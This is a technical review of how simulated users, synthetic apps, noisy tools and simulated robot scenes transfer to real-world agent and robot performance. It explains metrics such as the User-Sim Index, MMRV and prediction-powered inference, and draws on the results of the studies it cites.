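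The benefit depended on the task. Compared with the simplest role-playing simulator, the fine-tuned one raised the share of satisfied checklist items by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, 11.8 in role play and 10.2 in editing. The difference was not significant in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that tasks with a correct answer depend mostly on problem-solving ability, which neither simulator changed much.

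Using a larger model as the simulator helped only if it was fine-tuned. Without fine-tuning, replacing the 14-billion-parameter role-player with a newer 32-billion-parameter model moved the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one from 61.3 to 63.3 percent, which is within the margin of error. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the win rates were 67.9, 68.4 and 75.0 percent. A stronger role-player may write more fluently without behaving more like a person.

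They also paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. The judges' scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on messages from another period | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

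The two trained assistants look equally good in conversations with the role-player, and the difference between them shows only in conversations with the other simulators. Even those tests overstated the benefit of role-play training. The role-play-trained assistant scored 12 points above the untrained one, but people had no preference between the two. One likely reason is that the judges that scored the tests had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned what those judges score highly.

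Suh and colleagues compared two assistants, one trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the other with a role-player that started from real messages. When both talked to the fine-tuned simulator, the gap between them grew at later turns, much as a robot's small errors accumulate when they lead it into unfamiliar states.

In their comments, participants often described the assistant trained on realistic users as more personal and attentive to context, though some found its replies too long. They found the one trained on role-played users thorough but stiff and heavy on bullet points. Someone could adjust length and formatting afterwards, whereas keeping track of what the user wants is closer to strategy. The experiment didn't separate the two, and it didn't test any thresholds.

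### How closely simulated users resemble people

Zhou and colleagues compared simulated users with people on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent changes airline bookings and retail orders for a simulated customer. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer. The people were in three separate groups, each of which covered all the tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

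They summarize the comparison in the *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = ( D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100·(1 − ECE) + 100·(1 − MAE) ) / 6

The first four parts compare behaviour. D₁ covers communication style, such as politeness and message length. D₂ covers how much information the user gives at once, D₃ covers clarification and expressions of uncertainty, and D₄ covers reactions to errors. Each is an average over several measured features. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

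100 × 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages and people were in 15.3 percent, which gives a score of 48.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real users. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the absolute difference between the two success rates at each level, and average these differences, weighted by the number of tasks. The name comes from confidence calibration, but this metric doesn't use stated confidence. MAE is the average absolute difference between the simulator's and people's ratings of the same conversations, as a share of the rating scale.

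The groups of people scored 92.7 on the index when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Communication style accounts for about 7 of the 17 points between them, the ratings for about 4, and the difference in the agent's success rates for less than 1. A simulator could therefore gain several points by writing shorter, blunter messages, with little effect on whether the agent succeeds.

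The simulators still behaved differently from people in ways that should make an agent's work easier. They gave more specific information at once and complained less. Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. GPT-4o also changed its approach in 19 percent of messages, compared with 8 percent for people, who were more likely to push back. These measures rely on matching words and patterns across all messages, so they don't isolate reactions to actual errors. The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8 percent.

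#### Ratings that are too favourable

Simulated users also rated the agent differently from people. Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as the average simulator's. It overestimated how human-like people found the agent by 55 percent of the scale, and the overall score by 18 percent. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

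If a simulated user added the same amount to every rating, GRPO training would be unaffected, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average. Training would suffer if the ratings no longer distinguished between replies. A simulated user who rates almost every reply as natural gives the agent almost no incentive to become less robotic, as if the weight on that quality were close to zero. This is again an inference, since Zhou and colleagues did not train an agent on the ratings.

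The benchmark's automatic reward isn't a good substitute for people's ratings either. It depends on whether the final database matches the expected one. People rated 71 percent of the conversations with a reward of 0 as successful, and 33 percent of those with a reward of 1 as failures or only partial successes.

#### A conflict over fine-tuned simulators

UserLM-8B, a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, scored only 62.0 on the index, below most role-playing models. Yet Suh and colleagues trained their best assistant with a simulator built by a similar method. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this conflict. A τ-bench customer must follow detailed instructions about bookings and identification numbers. The agent succeeded less often with specialized simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following such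 instructions. That difficulty may also have lowered the simulators' index scores. Open-ended writing depends much less on following detailed instructions. The two studies also measure different things. The index measures how closely a simulator resembles people, and a simulator with a lower score might still train a better assistant.

Changing the prompt is not an easy fix. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks, some features moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains the simulator itself to show 13 realistic behaviours in customer-support conversations, including hidden preferences, shifting requirements and refusal to cooperate with clarifying questions.

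### Training with users who say less

If simulated users volunteer too much, one remedy is to train with users who say less. Bao and colleagues tested this by deleting sentences from a cooperative simulator's replies before the agent received them, leaving a marker in place of each one. The simulator wasn't told what had been deleted. The table shows the success rates of a 4-billion-parameter agent on retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

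| Training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% deleted | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% deleted | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with incomplete replies gave no advantage, even when the test replies were also incomplete. Mixing deletion rates or raising the rate gradually didn't clearly help either.

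When Bao and colleagues told the agent in its ToolWOZ prompt that replies might be incomplete, it asked roughly five times as often after a reply with deletions, but the trained agent's success changed by only −1.2 percentage points. They also went back to 150 points where a deletion seemed to have removed something the task needed, and found that restoring the original reply raised success by 11 percentage points. A single request to repeat the reply at that point recovered 41 percent of this gain, or 25 percent in the 105 cases that passed a later check. Asking after every deletion recovered only 12 percent of the gain.

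This limits how far the ticket example applies. The agent in that example could not distinguish incomplete requests from complete ones, so only how often it asked could be corrected. Bao and colleagues' agent marked as missing about half of the details it had already received, and it often failed to identify which requirement of the task was still open. Changing how often it asks cannot repair these errors, because they come from its control structure.

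The paper's own method, STAGPO, trains the agent to keep better track of missing information. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. Ordinary GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a useful question counts as much as a pointless repeated search in the same conversation. STAGPO finds turns in different conversations where the agent wrote down the same situation, and gives extra credit to those that led to better results. With 40 percent of sentences deleted, it raised ToolWOZ success from 74.8 to 81.5 percent for the larger agent and from 72.0 to 76.8 percent for a smaller one. The smaller agent asked more questions but needed fewer user replies overall.

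The larger agent also reached 80.8 percent when users gave incomplete replies, after STAGPO training on full replies only, so better tracking seems to transfer between these users. But all of them were simulated, and real customers don't mark where they left something out.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, did test with people. They took detailed descriptions of images, removed some of the details, and trained a language model to recover them by asking a simulated user. The user answered only what the assistant asked and volunteered nothing. The reward was the share of missing details, weighted by importance, that ended up in the assistant's final description:

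u = Σ wᵢχᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Both sums are over the removed details, where wᵢ is the importance of detail i and χᵢ is 1 if the assistant recovered it and 0 if not.

In 456 sessions, 76 people used assistants to reproduce reference images. The trained assistant helped them get significantly closer matches with significantly fewer questions. Its skill at choosing informative questions therefore transferred from simulated users to real ones. The result doesn't show whether the assistant stopped asking at the best point, which depends on how each person weighs answering another question against getting a better image.

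### Synthetic apps and websites

Training agents in real apps is slow and requires logins, and the agent's developers can't inspect the apps' databases to be sure whether it completed a task. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a small imitation app for each task. An agent first attempts the task in the real app, and the model uses the screenshots and actions from that attempt to reproduce the relevant pages. The model also writes a reward function that inspects the imitation app's data.

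Researchers trained an agent on 969 tasks from mini-apps in WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and tested it on 149 other tasks in the real apps.

| Training | Real tasks completed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 55 | 36.9% |
| Real apps, scored by a vision-language model | 61 | 40.9% |
| Imitation apps, scored by a vision-language model | 62 | 41.6% |
| Imitation apps, scored by the reward function | 63 | 42.3% |

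Cao, Ran and colleagues conclude that synthetic training beat training on the real apps, but the difference was two tasks, so it is safer to conclude that the two worked about equally well. With synthetic training, an action took 0.4 seconds instead of 4.8, and they estimate a saving of over $28,000 for each pass through the training tasks.

The skill that transferred was navigating an app to complete a task. The experiments did not test thresholds, such as how sure the agent should be before it places an order, but the example reward function suggests why these might matter. For an order of a beef burger without onions, the function gives half a point if the cart contains a burger and half a point if it contains no onions. As written, a burger with onions and an empty cart both score 0.5, though a real customer would usually prefer no order to a wrong one that they have to pay for. Like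 a language model trained without a penalty for wrong answers, an agent trained with this reward has no incentive to hold back when it is unsure.

#### Checking that the tasks are possible

Imitation websites can also be broken. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 websites with a language model and found that only 48.6 percent of the tasks on them were possible. Some sites had dead links or forms without a submit button. Their system represents each site as a set of pages, links, database records and tasks, then finds and repairs defects. This raised the share of possible tasks to 94.8 percent.

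They trained small policies, with fewer than 10 million parameters, on the original and repaired sites, then tested them on three existing benchmarks.

| Training | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only at the end | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, reward for progress | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The benchmarks are themselves simulated, so this is a sim-to-sim test. Clicking, typing and navigating carried over to sites the policy was not trained on. The gain was smallest on WebArena, which resembles the training sites least.

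The most common defects, placeholder text and malformed values, often left the task possible, while a missing button made every attempt fail. By the event-rate argument, an agent that is able to give up could also learn to do so too soon if it trains on sites full of impossible tasks, but Zhang, Cheng and colleagues did not measure this.

Their reward for each step is

r = success + 0.5·(Ψ′ − Ψ) − 0.2·rejected − 0.01

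where Ψ and Ψ′ are the agent's progress before and after the step, from 0 to 1, and "success" and "rejected" are each 1 or 0. The progress term is almost a potential-based reward, so it should have little effect on which policy is best. The two penalties do affect it. Roughly, an extra step to check a form is worth taking if it lowers the chance of a rejected update by more than 5 percentage points, because 0.01 is 5 percent of 0.2. A real bank or shop would have different costs. The transfer tests measured task success and the number of steps, which can't show whether this balance suited the new sites.

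### Tools with noise and errors

Tools can fail even when the agent uses them correctly. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies 22 types of changes, based on documented faults in real systems, to 199 tasks that require a tool call. The changes include typos in the request, extra tools with the same name as the right one, misleading descriptions of a tool's cost or speed, and errors such as timeouts during the tool call.

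They then applied domain randomization, as in robotics, to a 3-billion-parameter agent. They trained one version on about 4,000 clean examples and another on a similar number of altered ones. The altered examples never included tool errors, which occur only while a tool is running. Both versions were about 64 percent accurate on clean tasks, and the table shows how far accuracy fell from that level.

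| Change in the test | Clean training | Randomized training |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy or reworded text | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Extra, similar tools | 14.3 points | 14.7 points |
| Misleading cost or speed information | 45.0 points | 33.1 points |
| Tool errors | 31.5 points | 23.1 points |

The largest gain was on misleading information, which the randomized training had included. Accuracy on it rose from 18.8 to 30.3 percent. When *AgentRobustBench* left misleading information out of training, accuracy rose only to 23.0 percent, so most of the gain came from practice with the same kind of fault.

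The gain on tool errors is more surprising, because neither version had trained with them. The failures suggest that randomized training made the agent more likely to try again after an error. The agent with clean training gave up without another call in 380 cases and made a wrong call in 428, while the agent with randomized training gave up in 240 and made a wrong call in 462. It gave up 140 fewer times but made only 34 more wrong calls, so most of the additional attempts evidently succeeded. The paper describes this as a more persistent retry policy. Of these tool and website experiments, this one comes closest to measuring a threshold, in this case for trying again instead of giving up.

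The benchmark can't show whether the new threshold is right. Every error in it is temporary and occurs only on the first call, so a correct second call always earns full credit. Giving up earns no credit, and a wrong call scores no lower than giving up. Under these rules, the agent should always try again. In a real system, a refused login will usually be refused again, and repeating a payment after a timeout may charge the customer twice. An agent that learned to retry under the benchmark's rules would need a higher threshold in a real system, even if it still chose the right tool.

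## Comparing scores in simulation with scores in reality

Engineers also use simulators to test existing policies. A team with twenty candidate policies may have enough robot time to try three, so it runs all twenty in simulation and takes the best three to the robot. This only requires the simulator to rank the policies correctly. A team deciding whether a policy is good enough to deploy also needs the simulated success rate to be accurate, or at least wrong by a known amount. The most widely reported measures assess the ranking but not the accuracy of the success rates.

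In most of the robot studies below, the policies were trained on real demonstrations, and simulation was used only for testing. The measures work the same way for policies trained in simulation.

### The measures on three policies

Suppose engineers score three policies in both places.

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
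| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The last column gives each policy's signed performance gap. The average of these gaps, the *mean offset*, is −0.15, so this simulator underestimates real performance on average.

The *Pearson correlation* measures how close the points come to a straight line when simulated scores x are plotted against real scores y:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

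A correlation coefficient of 1 means that scores in simulation and reality fall exactly on a rising line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) proposed using this coefficient to judge simulators and called it the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*. For the three policies, it is 0.86.

*Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how costly the simulator's ranking mistakes are. If the simulator orders two policies differently from reality, the size of the violation is the difference between their real scores. MMRV takes the worst violation for each policy and averages over the N policies:

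MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |yᵢ − yⱼ| if the simulator misorders i and j, otherwise 0 )

Here the simulator ranks B above A, although A scores 0.2 higher in reality. The worst violation is 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, so the MMRV, which is the mean of these values, is 0.13 (the best possible value is 0).

Engineers can also fit a line that predicts real scores from simulated ones. For these policies, it is

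real = 0.09 + 1.14 × simulated

With a perfect simulator, a line fitted to real scores plotted against simulated scores would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope above 1 suggests that policies differ more in reality than in simulation.

Adding 0.3 to every simulated score gives 0.80, 0.85 and 0.50. The correlation is still 0.86, the MMRV is still 0.13, and the slope doesn't change. But the mean offset is now +0.15, and the intercept is −0.25. The simulator now overestimates real scores on average instead of underestimating them, and someone who looked only at the correlation and the MMRV would not notice. Halving every simulated score would also leave the correlation and the MMRV unchanged.

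### What MMRV adds to the correlation

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MMRV along with SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing robots that handle objects. Li, Hsu and colleagues objected that the Pearson correlation penalizes a simulator whose scores follow a curve instead of a line, even if the order is perfect, and that it can change drastically with a little noise when the policies are about equally good. Spearman's rank correlation solves the first problem because it uses only the order, but it ignores how far apart the reversed policies' scores are. In the example it is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if A were only 0.01 better than B, while MMRV would fall to 0.007.

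SIMPLER pastes photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and adjusts the textures of the objects and the robot to match. Li and colleagues used it to rank six policy checkpoints on three tasks and compared it with two alternatives that require fewer resources.

| How the policies are ranked | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded human actions | 0.308 | 0.375 |
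| Simulation with randomized appearance | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| Simulation matched to real images | 0.924 | 0.056 |

Engineers often choose between versions of a network by comparing their prediction error on held-out data, but for these robots that error predicted real success poorly. Randomizing the appearance of simulated images helps in training, but for testing it worked less well than matching their appearance to reality, because it made the images less realistic and some policies were more sensitive to this than others.

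MMRV also has quirks. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) built simulated scenes from phone scans using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can render from any viewpoint. It fitted the stiffness of soft objects to videos of a person handling them, and compared the result with scenes in IsaacLab, where the rope was modelled as a chain of rigid links.

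| Simulator | Rope threading: correlation | MMRV | Block pushing: correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian splatting | 0.901 | 0.174 | 0.915 | 0.108 |
| The same without colour matching | 0.714 | 0.343 | 0.529 | 0.354 |
| The same without fitted physics | 0.832 | 0.248 | 0.905 | 0.100 |
| IsaacLab | 0.237 | 0.270 | 0.649 | 0.196 |

On the rope task, IsaacLab has a better MMRV than the version without colour matching, despite a far lower correlation. Zhang and colleagues explain that nearly every policy did badly in IsaacLab, which left fewer ranking violations. Under Li and colleagues' formula, a tie in simulation counts only against the policy that did worse in reality, while a reversal counts against both. If a simulator scored A, B and C at zero, the MMRV would be 0.23, compared with 0.43 if it reversed their order. A simulator can therefore have a moderate MMRV even when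 every policy fails in it, which makes it useless for choosing between them.

### Right order, wrong level

In *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026), the policies ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality, but simulated success rates were mostly too low. The system reconstructs a workspace from a short video so that a planner can generate training data in it. To check the reconstruction, Sato and colleagues ran three policies in it and on the real robot arm. The tasks were putting a block into a bowl and putting a banana and a peach on a plate. The MMRV was 0 on both tasks, and the correlations between simulated and real success were 0.98 and 0.99. Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in five of the six comparisons and equal to it in the sixth.

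Each real score comes from 15 trials, so 7 points is a difference of about one trial, and no single comparison is strong evidence. But all five differences are in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in 16. The reconstruction probably underestimates real scores, as Sato and colleagues conclude.

Adding 10 points to every simulated score would bring those five policies within 4 points of reality but make the sixth 10 points too high. The sixth had the lowest success rate, and a policy that almost always fails has little room to do worse in simulation. The offset therefore probably shrinks near 0 and 100 percent, so adding the same number to every score may not correct all of them.

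Li and colleagues' own tests on opening and closing drawers also show that the MMRV can miss differences in how closely simulated success rates match real ones. They tested three policies with seven combinations of matched backgrounds and textures. In five of the seven, the MMRV was exactly 0.087, while the average gap between real and simulated success ranged from 0.198 to 0.328. The full method had the lowest MMRV, at 0.050, and the smallest average gap, at 0.136.

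Whether this matters depends on the decision. Sato and colleagues wanted a reconstruction good enough to generate training data, and Li and colleagues wanted a guide for improving policies, for which the order is enough. A company that will deploy only policies with at least 80 percent success would reject some good ones if it relied on a simulator that is 10 points too low. (The User-Sim Index for simulated customers does include a measure of level, the difference in the agent's success rates.)

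### Working policies in the wrong order

The reverse can also happen. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) describe a small four-legged research robot and its matching simulator in *The Open Ant*. They trained 2,304 walking policies in the simulator without domain randomization, then selected ten with simulated speeds spread evenly from 13 centimetres per second to 23, the highest speed of any policy. Each of the ten ran on the real robot for ten minutes without further training.

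All ten policies walked in the right direction, so direct transfer worked. But their ranking changed, and the fastest policy in simulation came sixth on the robot. Some of the slower policies also got tangled in the robot's power cable much more often. As Lupu and colleagues point out, improving a policy requires telling which of two is better, so an unreliable ranking makes it hard to find the best of many simulated policies.

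Spreading the ten policies over the whole range was a sensible way to test the simulator, but a team choosing one to deploy would compare only the top few. Their simulated speeds are almost the same, so the order among them would probably be even less reliable. The highest of 2,304 scores is also more likely than most to come partly from a simulator error that the policy exploits. The speeds alone don't show whether the fastest policy took steps of the wrong size or had a strategy that works only in simulation. Finding out requires tests on a single policy's settings, which the next section covers.

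### Failing in the same way

Two policies with the same success rate can fail for different reasons, so *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares what makes policies fail in simulation and in reality. It tests five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, on a real arm and in three simulators (VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM). The tests change the scene's appearance, the layout of objects, the wording of the instruction, or the objects themselves.

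For each policy, the sensitivity to a change d is

I_d = (S_max − S_d) / (S_max − S_min)

where S_d is the success rate under that change, and S_max and S_min are the policy's highest and lowest rates over all the changes. The least harmful change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. The table gives averages over the five policies.

| | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
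| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

New objects were the hardest change on the real robot and in REALM. A team that relied on VLA-Arena would have concluded that layout was the main weakness and might have collected the wrong training data.

REALM also ranked the policies most accurately, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.70, against 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. The paper concludes that a simulator with realistic failure patterns tends to rank policies better. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three simulators, which would fall in the expected order by chance one time in six.

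The sensitivity measure has the same limitation as the ranking measures. If a policy succeeds 70, 50, 60 and 30 percent of the time under the four changes, its sensitivities are 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 1. Subtracting 20 points from every rate gives the same sensitivities, as do rates of 70, 69, 69.5 and 68 percent. Similar sensitivities in simulation and reality therefore don't show that the changes lower the success rate by similar amounts in both.

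In a separate test in REALM, the banana in one task was replaced with five other objects, including a carrot and a hotdog, and the policies were briefly fine-tuned on each. Success rates changed, but the policies ranked in the same order. Rankings may therefore be more stable than success rates, even within one simulator.

### Replaying recorded actions

All these measures need several policies that have run in both places. *Offline replay error* needs only one recording. Engineers take the actions from a real run, replay them in the simulator from the same starting state, and measure how far the two trajectories drift apart. Aljalbout and colleagues define it as

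E_replay = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ s_sim,t − s_real,t ‖²

where s is the state at step t and T is the length of the run. It is cheap, and it can use recordings that already exist.

Li and colleagues set the stiffness and damping of SIMPLER's simulated arm using a similar error in the gripper's position and orientation. They then deliberately worsened these settings and ranked policies by how well they picked up a can.

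| Replay error | MMRV |
|---|---|
| 0.131 | 0.031 |
| 0.267 | 0.070 |
| 0.432 | 0.100 |

On this task, a simulator that reproduced recorded motion better also ranked policies better. But in the Franka experiments by Bronars and colleagues, policies transferred worst with the controllers whose simulators fitted their recordings best. A replay leaves out a policy's reactions, such as those that made the Franka arm vibrate, because the actions are fixed in advance. This can also make a simulator look worse than it is, since a small drift that a policy would correct at once keeps growing in a replay. A replay leaves out the camera too, so a simulator with unrealistic images can still reproduce recorded motion perfectly. A large replay error is a good reason to fix a simulator, but even a simulator with a small error may not rank policies correctly.

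### Few policies, close together

Robot trials are slow, so most correlations come from a handful of policies. With three policies, even a correlation of 0.98 is weak evidence. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, the correlation would exceed 0.98 about 6 percent of the time, and the simulator would rank all three policies correctly one time in six. *DREAM* reports a perfect ranking on both tasks, which is stronger evidence than a perfect ranking on one, but it tested the same three types of policy in both.

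The uncertainty in a correlation between simulated and real scores shrinks slowly as more policies are tested. For five policies and a correlation of 0.9, the usual approximate 95 percent interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a neural network as the simulator, reports a correlation of 0.989 for eight policies on a public leaderboard of real robot trials. The interval there is about 0.94 to 1.00, so eight policies can be enough to show a strong correlation when the measured value is this high.

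The number of trials per policy also affects the correlation. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the measured success rate has a standard error of 13 percentage points over 15 trials and 22 over 5. This noise lowers the correlation even if the simulator is perfect. In *RoboWorld*, the correlation rose as the number of simulated trials increased.

How far apart the policies are can matter more than either. Suppose a policy's real score equals its simulated score plus an independent error with standard deviation 0.1. If the simulated scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the expected correlation is

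0.25 / √(0.25² + 0.1²) = 0.93

If the standard deviation is only 0.05, the correlation is 0.45, even though the simulator is equally accurate in both cases. Several studies deliberately widen the range of performance. Li and colleagues included a checkpoint from the beginning of training, Zhang and colleagues used checkpoints from many stages, and Sato and colleagues added a policy trained from scratch. A wider range makes it easier to detect whether a simulator works at all, but it doesn't show that the simulator can separate two good policies.

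MMRV can instead make a simulator look better than it is. It can never exceed the largest difference between real scores, so five policies whose real scores are within 0.05 of each other will have an MMRV of at most 0.05 even if the simulator orders them at random. A low value is good evidence that the simulator ranks policies correctly only if their real scores differ a lot. Reports of either measure should therefore include the real scores, or at least their range.

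A correlation therefore describes a simulator together with a set of policies and tasks. SIMPLER's average correlation was 0.924 in Li and colleagues' tests, but only 0.402 in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, which used newer policies, a different robot and other tasks. A narrower range of scores can't fully explain the drop, because the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) also rose, from 0.056 to 0.128. SIMPLER must have ranked some policies in the wrong order even though their real scores were well apart.

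#### Pooling several tasks

Researchers can get more data points by pooling tasks. *H2RBench* (2026) computes its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task, and *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies at several levels of difficulty. But pooling mixes differences between tasks with differences between policies. Suppose two policies score 0.9 and 0.8 on an easy task and 0.2 and 0.1 on a hard one, and the simulator swaps the two scores on each task. The simulator ranks the policies wrongly on both tasks, yet the pooled correlation is 0.96 because both policies score much higher on the easy task in simulation and in reality. *H2RBench* avoids this problem with its MMRV, which it computes within each task. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports averages over seven tasks and five types of policy, with a correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV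 of 0.018. A high correlation and a low MMRV together are better evidence than a pooled correlation alone.

### Choosing the simulator after seeing the results

Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation models on a small wheeled robot in a laboratory and in a simulation built from a 3D scan of the same room. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between success in simulation and in reality was only 0.18. The main cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, while the real robot stopped. The models had learned to use the sliding to take shortcuts.

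Searching for the simulator settings with the highest correlation between simulated and real scores raised the correlation to 0.844. On a second score that also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of misordered pairs of policies fell from 9 to 5 out of 36.

The improved figures are probably somewhat too high because they come from the same nine policies used in the search. If engineers tried 20 independent settings whose scores had no relation to reality, the best of the 20 correlations across nine policies would typically be about 0.63. A value of 0.844 would be unusual even then, and the sliding provides a physical reason for the improvement, so most of it is likely to be real. The approximate 95 percent interval is still wide, from 0.41 to 0.97, and does not account for the search.

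*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* has the same weakness in its advice on fine-tuning. The paper fine-tuned policies on 5, 10 or 20 demonstrations per task in REALM before testing them there. Ten worked best, raising the average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. With 20, the failure patterns matched reality less well than with none, perhaps because the policies had memorized the simulated tasks. The idea that a little fine-tuning helps and too much hurts is reasonable, but the choice of ten depends on the same real results that the paper uses to measure the improvement, and those results cover only five policies.

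A fairer test is to fix the simulator and then use it to predict a new real-world result. Li and colleagues did this after noticing that one policy, Octo-Base, was very sensitive to the colour of the simulated arm. It never succeeded with the original colours but succeeded 29.3 percent of the time with one adjusted version. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less affected. They then covered the real arm in several kinds of gift wrap, and Octo-Base was again more sensitive than RT-1-X. This is one comparison between two policies, but nobody could have tuned the simulator to fit the result because the real test came afterwards.

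### Correcting simulated scores with paired trials

An engineer can estimate a policy's real success rate even when the simulator's scores are too high or too low. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) measure the simulator's average error on a small number of cases and subtract it from the average score on a large number of simulated ones. They use prediction-powered inference, a statistical method developed for combining a few human labels with many machine predictions.

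The procedure begins with a random sample of situations, such as different objects to pick up. The policy attempts all of them in simulation and a random subset of n on the real robot. If Y is the real score and f the simulated score for the same situation, and N is the number of situations that ran only in simulation, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ

The first sum, called the *rectifier*, covers only the paired trials and measures how far off the simulator is on average. The second sum covers every simulated trial.

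Suppose the policy averages 0.62 on 60 real objects and 0.50 on the same objects in simulation, so the rectifier is +0.12. If the average over all 760 simulated objects is 0.47, the estimate is 0.47 + 0.12 = 0.59. This is lower than 0.62 because the 60 objects were slightly easier than average, at least in simulation. A constant error in the simulated scores, which correlation and MMRV do not detect, does not change the estimate. For example, adding 0.3 to every simulated score would raise the average over all 760 objects by 0.3 and lower the rectifier by the same amount.

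Badithela and colleagues also compute a confidence interval for the estimate, assuming only that the scores lie between known limits. The interval is valid for any number of trials and any simulator, though a bad simulator makes it wider.

#### Why a low correlation removes the benefit

With very many simulated trials, the second term is almost free of noise, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the rectifier. Its variance per trial is

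Var(Y − f) = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and ρ is their correlation across the paired trials. Real trials alone have a variance of σ_Y². The simulator therefore helps only if

ρ > σ_f / (2σ_Y)

If the simulated and real scores vary equally, subtracting one from the other reduces the variance only when their correlation is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.72 the variance falls by 44 percent, and at 0 it doubles, because subtracting an unrelated score only adds noise.

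Badithela and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials at a time. They gave partial credit for a successful grasp. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the other was a general-purpose model, π₀, fine-tuned on seven objects.

| Policy and starting positions | Paired correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
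| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π₀, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π₀, the three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulated objects narrowed the 90 percent interval from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulation would have helped little, because the interval was already close to the limit set by the rectifier.

The two rows for π₀ differ only by one starting position. That position was hard both in simulation and in reality, which produced most of the correlation. Among the three easier positions, simulation scores did not predict which objects the robot would drop. This is the same restricted-range effect as before, but across situations instead of policies.

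The paired correlation also differs from the sim-to-real correlation coefficient because it compares situations for a single policy, whereas the coefficient compares policies after averaging over situations. A simulator could rank policies almost perfectly, as in *DREAM*, and still be useless for predicting which objects a given policy will drop. To raise the paired correlation, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in simulation and in reality, and averaged each simulated score over 20 slightly different positions around the real one.

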